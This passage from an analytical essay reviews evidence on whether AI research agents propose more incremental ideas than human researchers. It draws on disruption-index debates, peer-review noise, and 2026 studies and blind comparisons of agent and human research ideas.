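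The share of entries with missing references falls over time, so better record-keeping can look like declining disruption. Holst and colleagues also shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references. The disruption index fell almost as it had in the real data, even though random citations contain no information about which work disrupted which. Once they adjusted for the missing references, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

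*Nature* published the critique in August 2026, with a reply. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that his team reran the analysis with the critics' own data, exclusions and statistical model and still found a decline, as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. Park's team also objects that a fifth of the works in the critics' data are editorials, obituaries, book reviews and other non-research items. VUB, Holst's university in Brussels, maintains that almost all of the decline disappears, but that this does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. The critique's final title is more cautious than the 2024 one, stating that the errors "can partially drive" the decline.

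The Economist describes another objection from Alexander Petersen and colleagues, who argue that the average disruption index should fall anyway as the number of papers available to cite grows. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index as a measure of innovation altogether. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not fully resolved but that a compromise might be emerging.

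The missing references are well documented, so the original 90% figure is probably too high, but a smaller decline may be real. Either way, the index is little help in judging agents, because the disputed trend ends around 2010, before deep learning became dominant in the field, and agents' papers have not yet had five years to collect citations.

### The projects nobody sees

All of these studies start with published papers, so they leave out projects that researchers abandoned or reviewers rejected. This omission could make human researchers look either more or less cautious than they are.

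Suppose a laboratory starts 100 projects, 70 of them incremental and 30 bold. The table shows two ways these projects might become published papers.

| | Small steps published | Bold projects published | Bold share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most bold projects fail | 42 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 7% |
| Reviewers reject most small steps | 14 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 46% |

The researchers had the same taste in both cases, but someone who read only their papers would call them timid in the first and adventurous in the second.

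Both effects probably occur in machine learning, at different stages. Bold projects may fail more often before anyone writes them up, and reviewers may then reject the most incremental of the finished papers. The balance between the two is hard to estimate because much of the evidence is missing.

Some rejected research is public. After review, ICLR reveals who wrote every submission, including the rejected ones, so researchers can compare accepted and rejected work. ICML publishes the reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree. But rejected submissions are still finished papers, and ideas that a student dropped after a week leave no public record.

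Agents usually leave a record of their experiments. Safdar and Saadeldin had a record of every experiment their agent ran, so they could count its five failed variations in a row. Human researchers also try several variations in a row that fail, but they tend to leave them out of their papers. Comparing an agent's full log with a person's publications therefore makes the agent look more repetitive than it would if the person had also kept a full log.

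### How much luck is involved

Acceptance also depends partly on luck. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, that share would have been about 77%.

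NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed about 23% of them. The organizers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would have changed if they had run the process again. Recommendations for a "spotlight", a rank above an ordinary poster, were no more reliable. Each committee recommended about two dozen papers, and the other committee rejected more than half of those from the conference.

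Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the 2014 submissions and found that reviewers' scores correlated with citations seven years later for the rejected papers but not for the accepted ones. This suggests that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, an attacker released the identities of many authors and reviewers, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. The conference reset every score to its value before the authors replied and froze the discussion (ICLR, 2026). Any study that uses that year's accepted papers as its human baseline should account for this disruption to peer review.

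With this much noise, a large sample of accepted papers can still show what a conference tends to favor, but a single accepted paper is weak evidence about the human or agent that wrote it.

### Which humans to compare agents with

Suppose an agent combines two known ways of learning from networks, tests the combination on two standard datasets, and finds that it works slightly better than either method alone. Whether that makes the agent unusually incremental depends on how incremental human research is.

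An AI agent's project would probably look minor next to an oral presentation at a leading conference, but so would most human submissions. ICML selected only about one in 147 of its 2026 submissions for oral presentation, so a fairer test would compare those papers with the best of about 150 projects by the agent. The teams behind the work may also have very different resources. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, 55% of the highly cited papers from 2018 and 2019 had an author from a company, and some companies can afford experiments that a student cannot.

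The same project might look fairly normal next to the median accepted conference paper. ICML and NeurIPS both count a well-reasoned combination of known techniques as original. The agent's project would still need to be sound and useful enough to pass review, and most human submissions are not.

Workshops have a lower bar for acceptance, but their papers aren't necessarily more incremental, because workshops also attract ambitious ideas that aren't ready for the main conference. An agent's papers could be as sound as the average workshop paper and still be less ambitious.

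A student's first idea is the closest match to an agent's raw proposal, because neither has gone through months of failed experiments or review. Such ideas are rarely made public, so researchers have to ask people to write them down, giving them the same problem, information, time, compute and goal as the agent.

The same agent could therefore be more incremental than published papers but less so than students' first ideas. The comparison with students is the relevant one for a professor deciding whether to ask an agent or a new student for project ideas. Someone who wants to know whether agents will invent something as influential as the transformer would need to compare them with the rare papers that changed the field, a standard that almost all human researchers also fail to meet.

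## Agent ideas and human papers drawn from the same literature

Four studies from 2026 gave agents the same literature that human researchers had drawn on for published papers, then compared the projects the agents proposed with those papers. In all four, the agents' ideas differed from the human papers. How much of the difference reflects caution depends on which papers the agents received and which humans they were compared with.

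### Distance from the starting papers

Tang and Yang ran the largest of the four studies. They sorted papers from 12 fields of science into 155 research areas by the references they shared, and drew 11,520 sets of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. Five agent designs then proposed projects from the titles and abstracts in each set. The simplest made a single request to a language model. The other four followed published systems, including the idea-generating part of The AI Scientist, and most of these could search for other papers available at the time. Together the designs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

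Tang and Yang compared the agents' ideas with human follow-on papers, meaning later papers that cited at least one of the five seeds. The agents' ideas had an average exploration distance of 0.322 from their seeds, compared with 0.410 for the follow-on papers. Those distances correspond to angles of about 47 and 54 degrees. Tang and Yang found this gap in every field and in each of the four years they tested.

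This is less direct evidence for the complaint than it looks. The agent received all five seeds, while a human author needed to cite only one of them, perhaps just for its dataset, and may never have heard of the other four. Tang and Yang still measured both the agent's ideas and the human papers from the average direction of all five.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each pair of seeds has a cosine similarity of $c = 0.401$, the average for pairs of human papers in a research area. An exact copy of one of the five seeds then has a similarity of $\sqrt{(1+4c)/5}$ to their centroid, so its exploration distance is 0.278, a little below the agents' average.

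An agent's idea at a distance of 0.322 that draws equally on all five seeds would have a similarity of 0.49 to each one. A human follow-on paper could have a similarity of 0.53 to the seed it cites, be no closer to the other four than a typical paper in the area, and end up at a distance of 0.41. The human paper would score as more exploratory even though it was closer to its source than the agent's idea was to any of its own. Real seeds are probably closer together than in this example, because Tang and Yang chose related ones, but their result is compatible with human authors taking smaller steps than the agents.

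The problem disappears when there is only one background paper. In those cases, Sinhahajari and colleagues found that the human researchers' questions were slightly closer to that paper than the models' were.

The agents' instructions also affect their ideas. Tang and Yang point out that every design's prompt calls for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's requires an idea "unlike anything seen before". But the same prompts also limit the ideas. ResearchAgent's model must keep one of the five papers as "the focal point" of its problem. Agent Laboratory's prompt calls for a very simple experiment, and The AI Scientist's calls for a project that an academic lab could afford.

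Average distance ranged from 0.265 for the single request to 0.382 for Agent Laboratory, 0.027 below the human papers. The agent designs differed more from one another than agents as a whole did from humans. Agent Laboratory's score may partly reflect its prompt, which calls for machine learning models in every plan, whatever the field. A project on forest governance could move away from its seeds just by becoming a machine learning project.

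The results don't support another objection, that the gap arose because the language models were weak. Four of the five were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced only about 1% of the ideas, all from seeds published in 2022. If weak models caused the gap, GPT-5.4's ideas should have been the farthest from the seeds. They were the closest, at 0.289, while those from the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, were the farthest, at 0.337. This comparison can't settle the matter, because it relies on one model tested on one year of papers.

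A different way of comparing ideas with earlier work suggests the opposite. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. They compared the agents' proposals with 11,566 papers that human researchers released between January and August 2026. One language model summarized the contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan of each proposal and paper. A second language model judged whether two summaries agreed on each of these parts.

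In one check, Zhong and colleagues compared human papers and agent proposals with the earlier literature on automated research. About 3.4% of the human papers restated an earlier approach, compared with at most 0.5% of the proposals from the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When they compared whole summaries and gave more weight to rarer kinds of overlap, the human papers repeated 10.3% of their content and the proposals repeated 4.2% to 6.3%.

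Zhong and colleagues warn that this does not make the proposals more original, because some of the human papers continue earlier work by the same group. The caution is fair, but continuing one's own earlier work is also one of the most common forms of incremental research. The check covers only one model and one area, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents always stay closer to existing work than humans do.

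### The range of ideas

The evidence that agents' ideas cover a narrower range is stronger, although the size of the effect depends heavily on the setup. For each research area, Tang and Yang compared the breadth of the agents' ideas with that of an equal number of human seed papers. The agents' ideas had a breadth of 0.554, which is 7.5% lower than the papers' 0.599, a difference of about three degrees.

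Some of this gap may come from the task. An idea that blends five papers lies somewhere between them, so a set of such ideas usually varies less than the papers themselves. Human papers also blend their sources, but human researchers could choose those sources from the whole literature. However, mixing agents did not close the gap. Ideas from different agent designs were 0.572 apart on average, and ideas from different language models 0.570, both still below the human figure.

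Tang and Yang also checked whether the ideas anticipated where each field was going. Of the most common 10% of keywords in the following year's papers, the agents' ideas covered 28.5% and the follow-on papers covered 36.5%. The follow-on papers had an advantage because their authors were writing during that year and could react to new results, whereas the agents could search only older papers. The language models' training data may have included some later work, which would have helped the agents.

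This is a questionable test of boldness in any case, because ideas score higher when they use terms that are about to become popular. A researcher who follows the crowd into next year's favorite topic would outscore one who works on something unfashionable.

The supplement gives separate figures for computer science. In this table, a negative number means that the agents scored lower than the humans:

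| | All fields | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | -0.045 | -0.032 |
| Distance from seeds | -0.088 | -0.069 |
| Coverage of next year's keywords | -8.0 points | -6.8 points |
| Estimated impact | -0.105 | -0.161 |

The first three gaps are somewhat smaller in computer science than overall, but the gap in estimated impact is larger there than in any other field. GPT-5.4 is an exception on impact, since its ideas scored about the same as the human papers across all fields (0.472 against 0.464).

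These figures are only a loose guide to machine learning. The computer science areas included cognitive radio networks, error-correcting codes and image fusion, as well as applications of machine learning. An earlier version of the study reportedly covered only AI and machine learning. The field figures also don't fit the overall ones. The gaps in distance for the 12 fields average 0.064, and none is larger than the overall gap of 0.088, even though each field supplied the same number of seed sets. The direction of the computer science results is therefore more trustworthy than their size.

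Zhong and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the narrowness comes from asking one model the same question many times. They had each model write 300 proposals per area under four setups. In the most basic setup, the agent received only the definition of the area. In another, it also received a topic drawn from earlier papers in proportion to how common the topic was. They measured how much of each proposal's summary was not shared with any similar proposal in the set.

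In the area of machine learning systems, Qwen3.8-27B scored 32% on this measure when given only the area and 74% when given a topic. The human papers scored 85%. The comparison with humans slightly favors the agents, because there were 17 times as many human papers and a larger set contains more near neighbors. Set size can't explain the rise from 32% to 74%, since both sets had 300 proposals from the same model.

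The agent's proposals also covered fewer kinds of task than the human papers. Zhong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 1,136 proposals on automated research, matching the number of human papers. The proposals covered 36 kinds of task when the agent was given only the area and 125 when it was given a topic, while the human papers covered 200.

Human researchers already have this variety because they differ in training, supervisors and datasets. Hundreds of runs of one model are more like one person answering the same question hundreds of times, and none of the four studies includes that kind of human baseline. The narrowness still matters to anyone who plans to run thousands of copies of an agent, but assigning topics seems to be an easy way to reduce it.

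### Recombination as the typical agent idea

The two groups differ most clearly in how they put ideas together. Chen and colleagues started with 11,683 human papers, about half from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and the rest from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model picked out a handful of earlier papers that had most directly shaped its idea. Nine language models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one idea each, in a single request rather than an agent run.

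By Chen and colleagues' labels, the models' ideas were much more often motivated by bridging separate literatures and built by synthesizing existing approaches:

| | Human papers | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging, all papers | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Synthesis, all papers | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Bridging, machine learning only | 14.0% | 58.7% to 82.3% |
| Synthesis, machine learning only | 6.6% | 35.5% to 59.9% |

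In machine learning, even the model with the least bridging, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did it about four times as often as the human authors.

An agent also tended to combine elements of earlier papers. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), Si, Chu and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the references behind each of 152 papers selected for oral presentation at ICLR 2026, along with a broad direction such as "LLM Reasoning". The agent had no internet access and ran on a model whose training ended before the papers appeared. A language model judged that 78.4% of the agent's ideas combined elements of the references. In 20 cases the researchers checked by hand, 17 of the agent's ideas mainly combined existing elements in this way, and none of the human ideas did.

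Chen and colleagues' prompt may have encouraged combinations, because it describes the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and tells it to look for research gaps across the papers. They tested this by rewriting the prompt in more neutral language. Bridging fell from 49.7% to 44.9% of ideas for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

So the word "synthesizing" was not the main cause. But the new prompt still gave the model a group of papers and asked it to find gaps and propose one coherent idea, so the task itself may have invited bridging. A stronger test would give the model a single paper, or the results of a failed experiment, and check whether it still proposed a combination.

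The choice of papers may also encourage bridging. A language model compiled each list by working backward from the finished human paper and keeping earlier work that the human authors probably needed to come up with the idea. Someone given six papers and no explanation of why they belong together might reasonably guess that they should connect them. The human authors didn't have to guess, because they had a reason for reading each paper.

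One of Chen and colleagues' own results shows how closely these lists fit the human papers. They measured how evenly each idea's similarity was spread over the papers on its list, where 1 is perfectly even. The human ideas scored 0.72, and those of the two models they tested scored 0.65 and 0.67. If the models were simply better at drawing on all the listed papers, their ideas should have scored higher than the human ones.

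The human and model ideas were also written up differently. The human ideas came from a prompt that asked for a paper's innovation, its departure from earlier work and its key insight, while the models had to write a motivation that synthesized the research gap. A labeler might find more bridging in the models' text even if the underlying projects were similar.

Si and colleagues' result has a related weakness. Their agent had no internet access, so it could build only on a folder of reference papers and what the model had learned in training. None of the 20 human papers was a combination, but all of them were oral presentations, which are among the most highly rated work at the conference. Ordinary accepted papers presumably include some combinations.

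These objections probably explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of a fourfold difference. Models also varied a great deal under the same prompt, which suggests that some of the tendency comes from the models.

Letting the models reason longer did not help. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reason at length before answering, bridging rose from 49.7% to 71.1% of its ideas and synthesis from 38.7% to 52.2%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, bridging rose from 52.2% to 59.1% and synthesis from 22.5% to 30.7%. Fuller information about the earlier papers did not help either. In a smaller test on 1,000 papers, both models produced more bridging ideas when they read the full text and worked from their own summaries than when they worked from the abstracts.

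Different models also arrived at similar combinations. Given the same earlier papers, ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to each other, but only 0.72 and 0.78 to the human idea.

Chen and colleagues then reduced each idea to one sentence and looked at its main verb. The verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of ideas from those two models, compared with about 2.4% of human ideas. Humans used "replace" in 9.1% of ideas and the models in 0.9%. Humans also used "decouple", meaning to separate two mechanisms that earlier work had treated as one, about ten times as often as the models did.

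Zhong and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. Some language models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each piece of text. If the experts don't all fit in fast memory, fetching them slows the model down. In the human paper, researchers retrained the router to favor experts it had used recently. In one proposal, an agent left the model unchanged and added a system around it to predict which experts were needed and fetch them early. The language model behind that agent also produced a proposal that retrained the router, so it was capable of the more direct solution. Zhong and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, so it does not show how often either kind of proposal occurs.

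The human solution here is, if anything, the smaller step, since it changes only one component. Chen and colleagues likewise describe the typical human idea as a narrow, local change to one assumption or mechanism. Replacing a component may therefore be more incremental than merging two systems. The human papers do seem to contain a specific diagnosis of what is wrong more often.

Even that advantage is smaller for some models. An automatic rater scored each idea from 0 to 3 on how precisely it identified a limiting factor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60, the human papers 2.56 and Qwen3-8B 1.76. Claude still relied heavily on recombination, but the rater flagged only 0.1% of its ideas as superficial combinations, compared with 20.6% of Qwen3-8B's.

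### Finding the problem but missing the approach

If agents do stay close to human work, they might do so more in the problems they choose than in the solutions they propose. Tang and Yang found that only 10.5% of the agents' ideas contained a research question absent from the seed papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. In computer science and engineering, the agents almost always kept an existing question. However, Tang and Yang applied these labels only to the agents' ideas. Human follow-on papers may keep existing questions nearly as often, since follow-on work usually builds on a question someone has already asked.

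Si and colleagues turned each human idea into a checklist covering its problem, research gap, motivation and method. They gave the corresponding agent idea one point for each item it matched and half a point for a partial match. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's ideas averaged 0.15. The best idea for each paper averaged 0.29, but Si and colleagues picked it after seeing the checklist scores, which the agent could not have done.

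Even in those best ideas, the agent fully recovered 42% of the items about the problem and only 12% of those about the method. When it had to plan experiments for a finished research idea it was given, it scored 0.36 and tended to default to common models and standard metrics.

The comparison lacks a score for a second human researcher given the same references and the words "LLM Reasoning". That person would probably not reinvent the original paper either, so 0.29 can't count as a shortfall without that score. The agent's scores rose as Si and colleagues made the direction more specific, which suggests that a low score partly reflects how many reasonable projects a broad direction leaves open.

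Zhong and colleagues partly answer this by also comparing the 2026 papers with one another. For each human paper, they checked whether any of the five most similar proposals matched its problem, motivation, approach and other parts, giving more weight to parts that rarely match. By this measure, human papers covered between 10.5% and 13.9% of one another's content, depending on the area. The agents averaged about 2%, which is 18% of the human level. That 18% is relative to a fairly low human score, so it does not mean that agents anticipated 18% of human ideas.

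The number of proposals does not explain the gap between the agents and humans. Sets up to 17 times larger improved the agents' score only slowly, and it leveled off well below the human score. The newer models also did not benefit from possibly having seen some of the 2026 papers during training. The four newer models reached only 14% of the human level, compared with 26% for the two trained before 2026.

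The human authors had an important advantage because they could read papers from 2026 and respond to the same new models and results, while the agents' literature stopped at the end of 2025. Zhong and colleagues therefore treat the human score as a reference line rather than the result of a contest under equal conditions.

They conclude that agents find the right problems much more readily than the right approaches. In the raw numbers this is plainly true. In machine learning systems, for example, the proposals of Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the problems of 7% to 12% of human papers, depending on the setup, and the approaches of about 1%. But human papers also match one another far more often on problems than on approaches, because an approach is more specific. The fairer comparison is with the human rate for each part. Zhong and colleagues published those figures for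 two models, and averaging them over the four areas and four setups gives the following:

| Matches as a share of the human rate | Problems | Approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 26% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 5% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash falls further behind on approaches, but Llama 4 Scout does not. The evidence that agents can identify what to work on but not how to do it is therefore weaker than it looks from the raw numbers.

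### Proposals that no human paper matched

An agent that disagrees with human researchers might have found something they overlooked. To test this, Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 people with reviewing experience to assess 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers. Half of each group had a counterpart on the other side, and half did not. Two reviews covered each document, and the reviewers did not know who or what had written it. The scores below run from 0 to 100:

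| | Expected success | Feasibility | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals with a human counterpart | 54 | 66 | 39 |
| Proposals without one | 47 | 61 | 38 |
| Human papers with an agent counterpart | 69 | 74 | 50 |
| Human papers without one | 72 | 76 | 49 |

The reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were the least likely to succeed. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that these were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. But the difference between the two groups of proposals is modest. Seven or eight points is about a third of a step on the reviewers' five-step scale, and each group had only 48 proposals.

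Reviewers could also often tell which proposals were AI-generated, even though the review was meant to be blind. They labeled the AI proposals as AI-generated 86% of the time, and the human papers 39% of the time. Reviewers may trust a proposal less if they suspect a machine wrote it, but that can't be the whole explanation. They identified DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals just as easily and still rated them above the human papers for presentation and contribution, and about equal for soundness. However, each model contributed only 16 proposals, so the results for any one model are uncertain.

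A less obvious problem is that the reviewers saw abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked. A proposal can only describe what its author hopes to find, so reviewers would find it much easier to predict success for the finished papers. This would widen the gap between humans and agents on expected success, but it would not explain why the matched proposals did better than the unmatched ones.

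Matching human work was not a reliable sign of quality either. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. Vaguer proposals may match more papers.

### Whether the agents chose easier problems

The complaint that agents play safe implies that they pick problems they can expect to solve. None of the four studies measured how hard the problems were or carried out the proposals to see which would work. The closest evidence is the reviewers' feasibility scores. Reviewers judged the agents' projects harder to carry out and less likely to succeed than the human ones. This may reflect poor planning rather than ambition, but it doesn't fit the claim that agents choose safe projects.

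An agent that keeps the question from a seed paper may still take on a hard project, because many of the hardest problems in machine learning are old.

The best evidence that agents favor safe projects comes from Zhong and colleagues' data on automated research. Building a benchmark made up 13% to 27% of the method labels on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals, depending on the setup, compared with 7% for the human papers. A benchmark is a fairly dependable project because the team will have something to publish even if its hypothesis turns out to be wrong. But a good benchmark can also redirect a whole field, and these data again cover only one model in one area.

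An agent's idea can differ from a human paper's by being either more or less incremental, and Si and colleagues' checklist and Zhong and colleagues' matching score would treat both cases alike. Suppose a human paper adds one term to a standard training objective. An agent that proposes the same change would get full marks for matching. An agent that proposes an even smaller change to something else would get no marks, and so would an agent that proposes to abandon the standard way of training.

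The four studies provide good evidence that language models rely heavily on recombination, and that one model asked repeatedly produces a narrow set of ideas unless someone varies the question. The evidence that each idea is a smaller step than a human would take is much weaker. The studies also compare the models' ideas with finished human papers rather than with researchers' first ideas.

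## Blind comparisons with graduate students and other researchers

A published paper is a demanding standard for an idea that an agent wrote in minutes. A fairer test gives people and an agent the same topic and template, then has reviewers score the ideas without knowing who wrote them. A team at Stanford University ran the best-known test of this kind in 2024, and reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the human ones. A year later, the team had researchers carry out ideas from both sources, and the agent's advantage disappeared.

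### Forty-nine people and one agent

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 people to write one research idea each. Of these, 46 (94%) were students, including 36 working on doctorates, nine on master's degrees and one on a bachelor's degree, but the median writer already had 10 papers and 125 citations.

The ideas had to be about prompting, which means improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions. Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as social bias or factual accuracy, and filled in a form with a problem, a motivation, a method and a step-by-step experiment plan. Writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. They received $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five ideas that reviewers liked best.

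The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024 that is now several generations old. It searched for papers on a topic, wrote 4,000 draft ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament in which the model picked the better idea from each pair. For each human idea, the team took one of the agent's top-ranked ideas on the same topic. The team also created a third group, for which Si, rather than the agent's ranking, chose among the agent's ideas.

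A language model then rewrote everything in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the agent's were right only half the time. In the main study, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas | Agent's ideas, ranked by the agent | Agent's ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
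| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty was statistically significant whether the team counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. But it was modest, at a little under half a standard deviation, so many human ideas scored higher than many of the agent's. The difference in feasibility was small enough to be due to chance.

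The reviewers' written comments bear more directly on whether the ideas were incremental. Reviewers described some human ideas as small changes to known techniques. In program-of-thought, an existing method, a language model writes code to solve a problem. One reviewer thought a human idea only added a step where the model decides whether to use code. Reviewers also thought some people had put feasibility ahead of excitement. They more often faulted the agent's ideas for being vague, using unsuitable datasets or needing too many resources. One of the agent's plans involved retraining a model with 176 billion parameters.

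### Why the students may have looked cautious

Most of the writers probably did not submit their best idea. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 said they had come up with their submitted idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. Students also have a good reason to save an excellent idea for a thesis.

Some of the students' apparent timidity may also have come from following the instructions. The team had asked both the people and the agent for projects that someone could finish within three months, and it later concluded that the people kept to that limit better.

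The agent also wrote far more drafts than a person could have considered in an afternoon on the task. It produced about 28,000 across the seven topics, and reviewers saw only 49 of them in the agent's own group, or about one in 570.

This apparent advantage probably explains little of the difference in novelty, because the agent was bad at choosing. When tested on the ideas that reviewers had liked most and least, the agent's ranking method was right 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Si's own choices scored about half a point higher overall than the agent's, but only 0.17 higher on novelty. The students' limited time and effort seem a likelier explanation. Paying similar researchers to submit their best idea would test this.

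### Novel ideas that repeat one another

Only about 200 of the 4,000 drafts on each topic were distinct, even though the agent's prompt listed the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. Si and colleagues counted a draft as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to that of any earlier draft. The share of new ideas fell with each batch until the total number of distinct ideas hardly grew.

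Even 200 may be too high. The team published a random sample of drafts with their nearest neighbors, and one pair is "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting". Both have a language model consider several answers at once and estimate its uncertainty from the spread among them. Their similarity is 0.77, so they would not count as duplicates.

This explains much of the apparent conflict with Tang and Yang's finding that agents' ideas cover a narrow range. Each reviewer read about four ideas, after the agent had removed most of its repeats, so the reviewers could not notice the repetition. An agent could propose the same unusual idea repeatedly and get a good novelty score each time.

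The quantum example also shows how an idea can sound further from existing work than it is. Without the physics, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" has the model answer as several experts, each with a confidence score, and looks at how much the scores vary. This differs only slightly from the common technique of sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. Rewriting the proposal in a neutral style doesn't fix the problem, because the physics analogy is part of its stated motivation.

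Reviewers can also miss outright borrowing. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents instead of rating their novelty. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without acknowledging it.

People do this too, and it's unclear how often a similar search would catch them. The Stanford team rejected one of its 50 original human submissions because it was essentially a paraphrase of a published abstract, but the team found it through a routine quality check rather than a determined search for sources.

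### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In their follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers turn ideas from the 2024 study into finished projects. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without being told its source. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the agent. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and each wrote a short paper of at least four pages. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code blind.

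The table compares the scores of the same ideas before and after someone carried them out:

| | Human, before | Human, after | Agent, before | Agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria. The ranking also reversed on all four, but the final differences are not statistically significant when each project counts once. When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human projects are significantly better on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but not on novelty. I would give the second analysis less weight because reviews of the same project are not independent.

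Reviewers of the original ideas had often assumed that the method would work, but reviewers of the finished projects could see the results. One of them marked down the agent's "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. These reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked. Poor execution is an unlikely explanation, since reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

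Luck probably contributed to the two-point drop. Before anyone carried them out, these 24 agent ideas averaged 5.38 overall. In the full 2024 study, the ideas the agent ranked highest averaged 4.83, and those Si chose averaged 5.32. The sample therefore included ideas that reviewers had liked unusually well, and noisy scores that start high tend to fall when new people do the scoring. But this would explain only about half a point of the drop.

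The fall in novelty is odd, because the proposed methods had not changed. Newer papers probably didn't make them look dated, since the human ideas were just as old and kept their score. Reviewers of the finished projects spent longer on each review (about 53 minutes, compared with 32), so they may have spotted more similarities to earlier work. Disappointing results may also have made the ideas seem less original, which would fit Liu and Zhai's evidence that reviewers' novelty scores are hard to separate from their view of quality. Either way, the agent's early lead is weak evidence that its ideas were less incremental than the students', and the final scores (4.73 and 4.90) are too close to show that they were more incremental.

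### Newer models

Both Stanford studies are now mainly of historical interest as measures of what models can do. There doesn't seem to be a full replication with a 2026 model and a new group of human idea writers, but several 2026 studies cover parts of the question.

Zhong and colleagues compared proposals from recent models with published papers in a blind review. They did not score novelty separately, and the closest measure was contribution. The proposals averaged 45 out of 100 on it and the papers averaged 54, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 64. The largest gap was in expected success, which resembles the Stanford result.

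*Ground, Iterate, Trace* reran the Stanford agent on two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, with 40 topics from across the sciences. It also ran the idea-generating part of the original AI Scientist on the same models. A panel of language models scored the ideas from 1 to 10:

| | Originality | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford agent, GPT-5.4 | 7.16 | 4.37 |
| The AI Scientist, GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 7.90 |
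| Stanford agent, GLM-5.2 | 6.45 | 3.40 |
| The AI Scientist, GLM-5.2 | 5.66 | 6.29 |

The same model can therefore look bold or cautious depending on the program around it. GPT-5.4 might seem cautious to someone who tried it only in The AI Scientist and reckless to someone who tried it only in the Stanford agent. The comparison included no human ideas, however, and these judges agree only loosely with human experts.

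In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), 35 teams of undergraduate and graduate students wrote one-page proposals on language processing and machine learning, some with an AI assistant and some without. Human reviewers found no significant difference in overall quality, but the two groups shared only one of the 20 research questions, so differences in the questions could have hidden an effect of the AI. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, gave the AI-assisted proposals higher scores. Revising the proposals a week later improved them in both groups.

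### How far to trust the experts

All of these results depend on reviewers who often disagree. In the 2024 Stanford study, one half of an idea's reviewers agreed with the other half 56.1% of the time about whether it was among the best or the worst, where chance is 50%. Agreement by the same measure was 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 submissions about language models, probably because those reviewers could see results.

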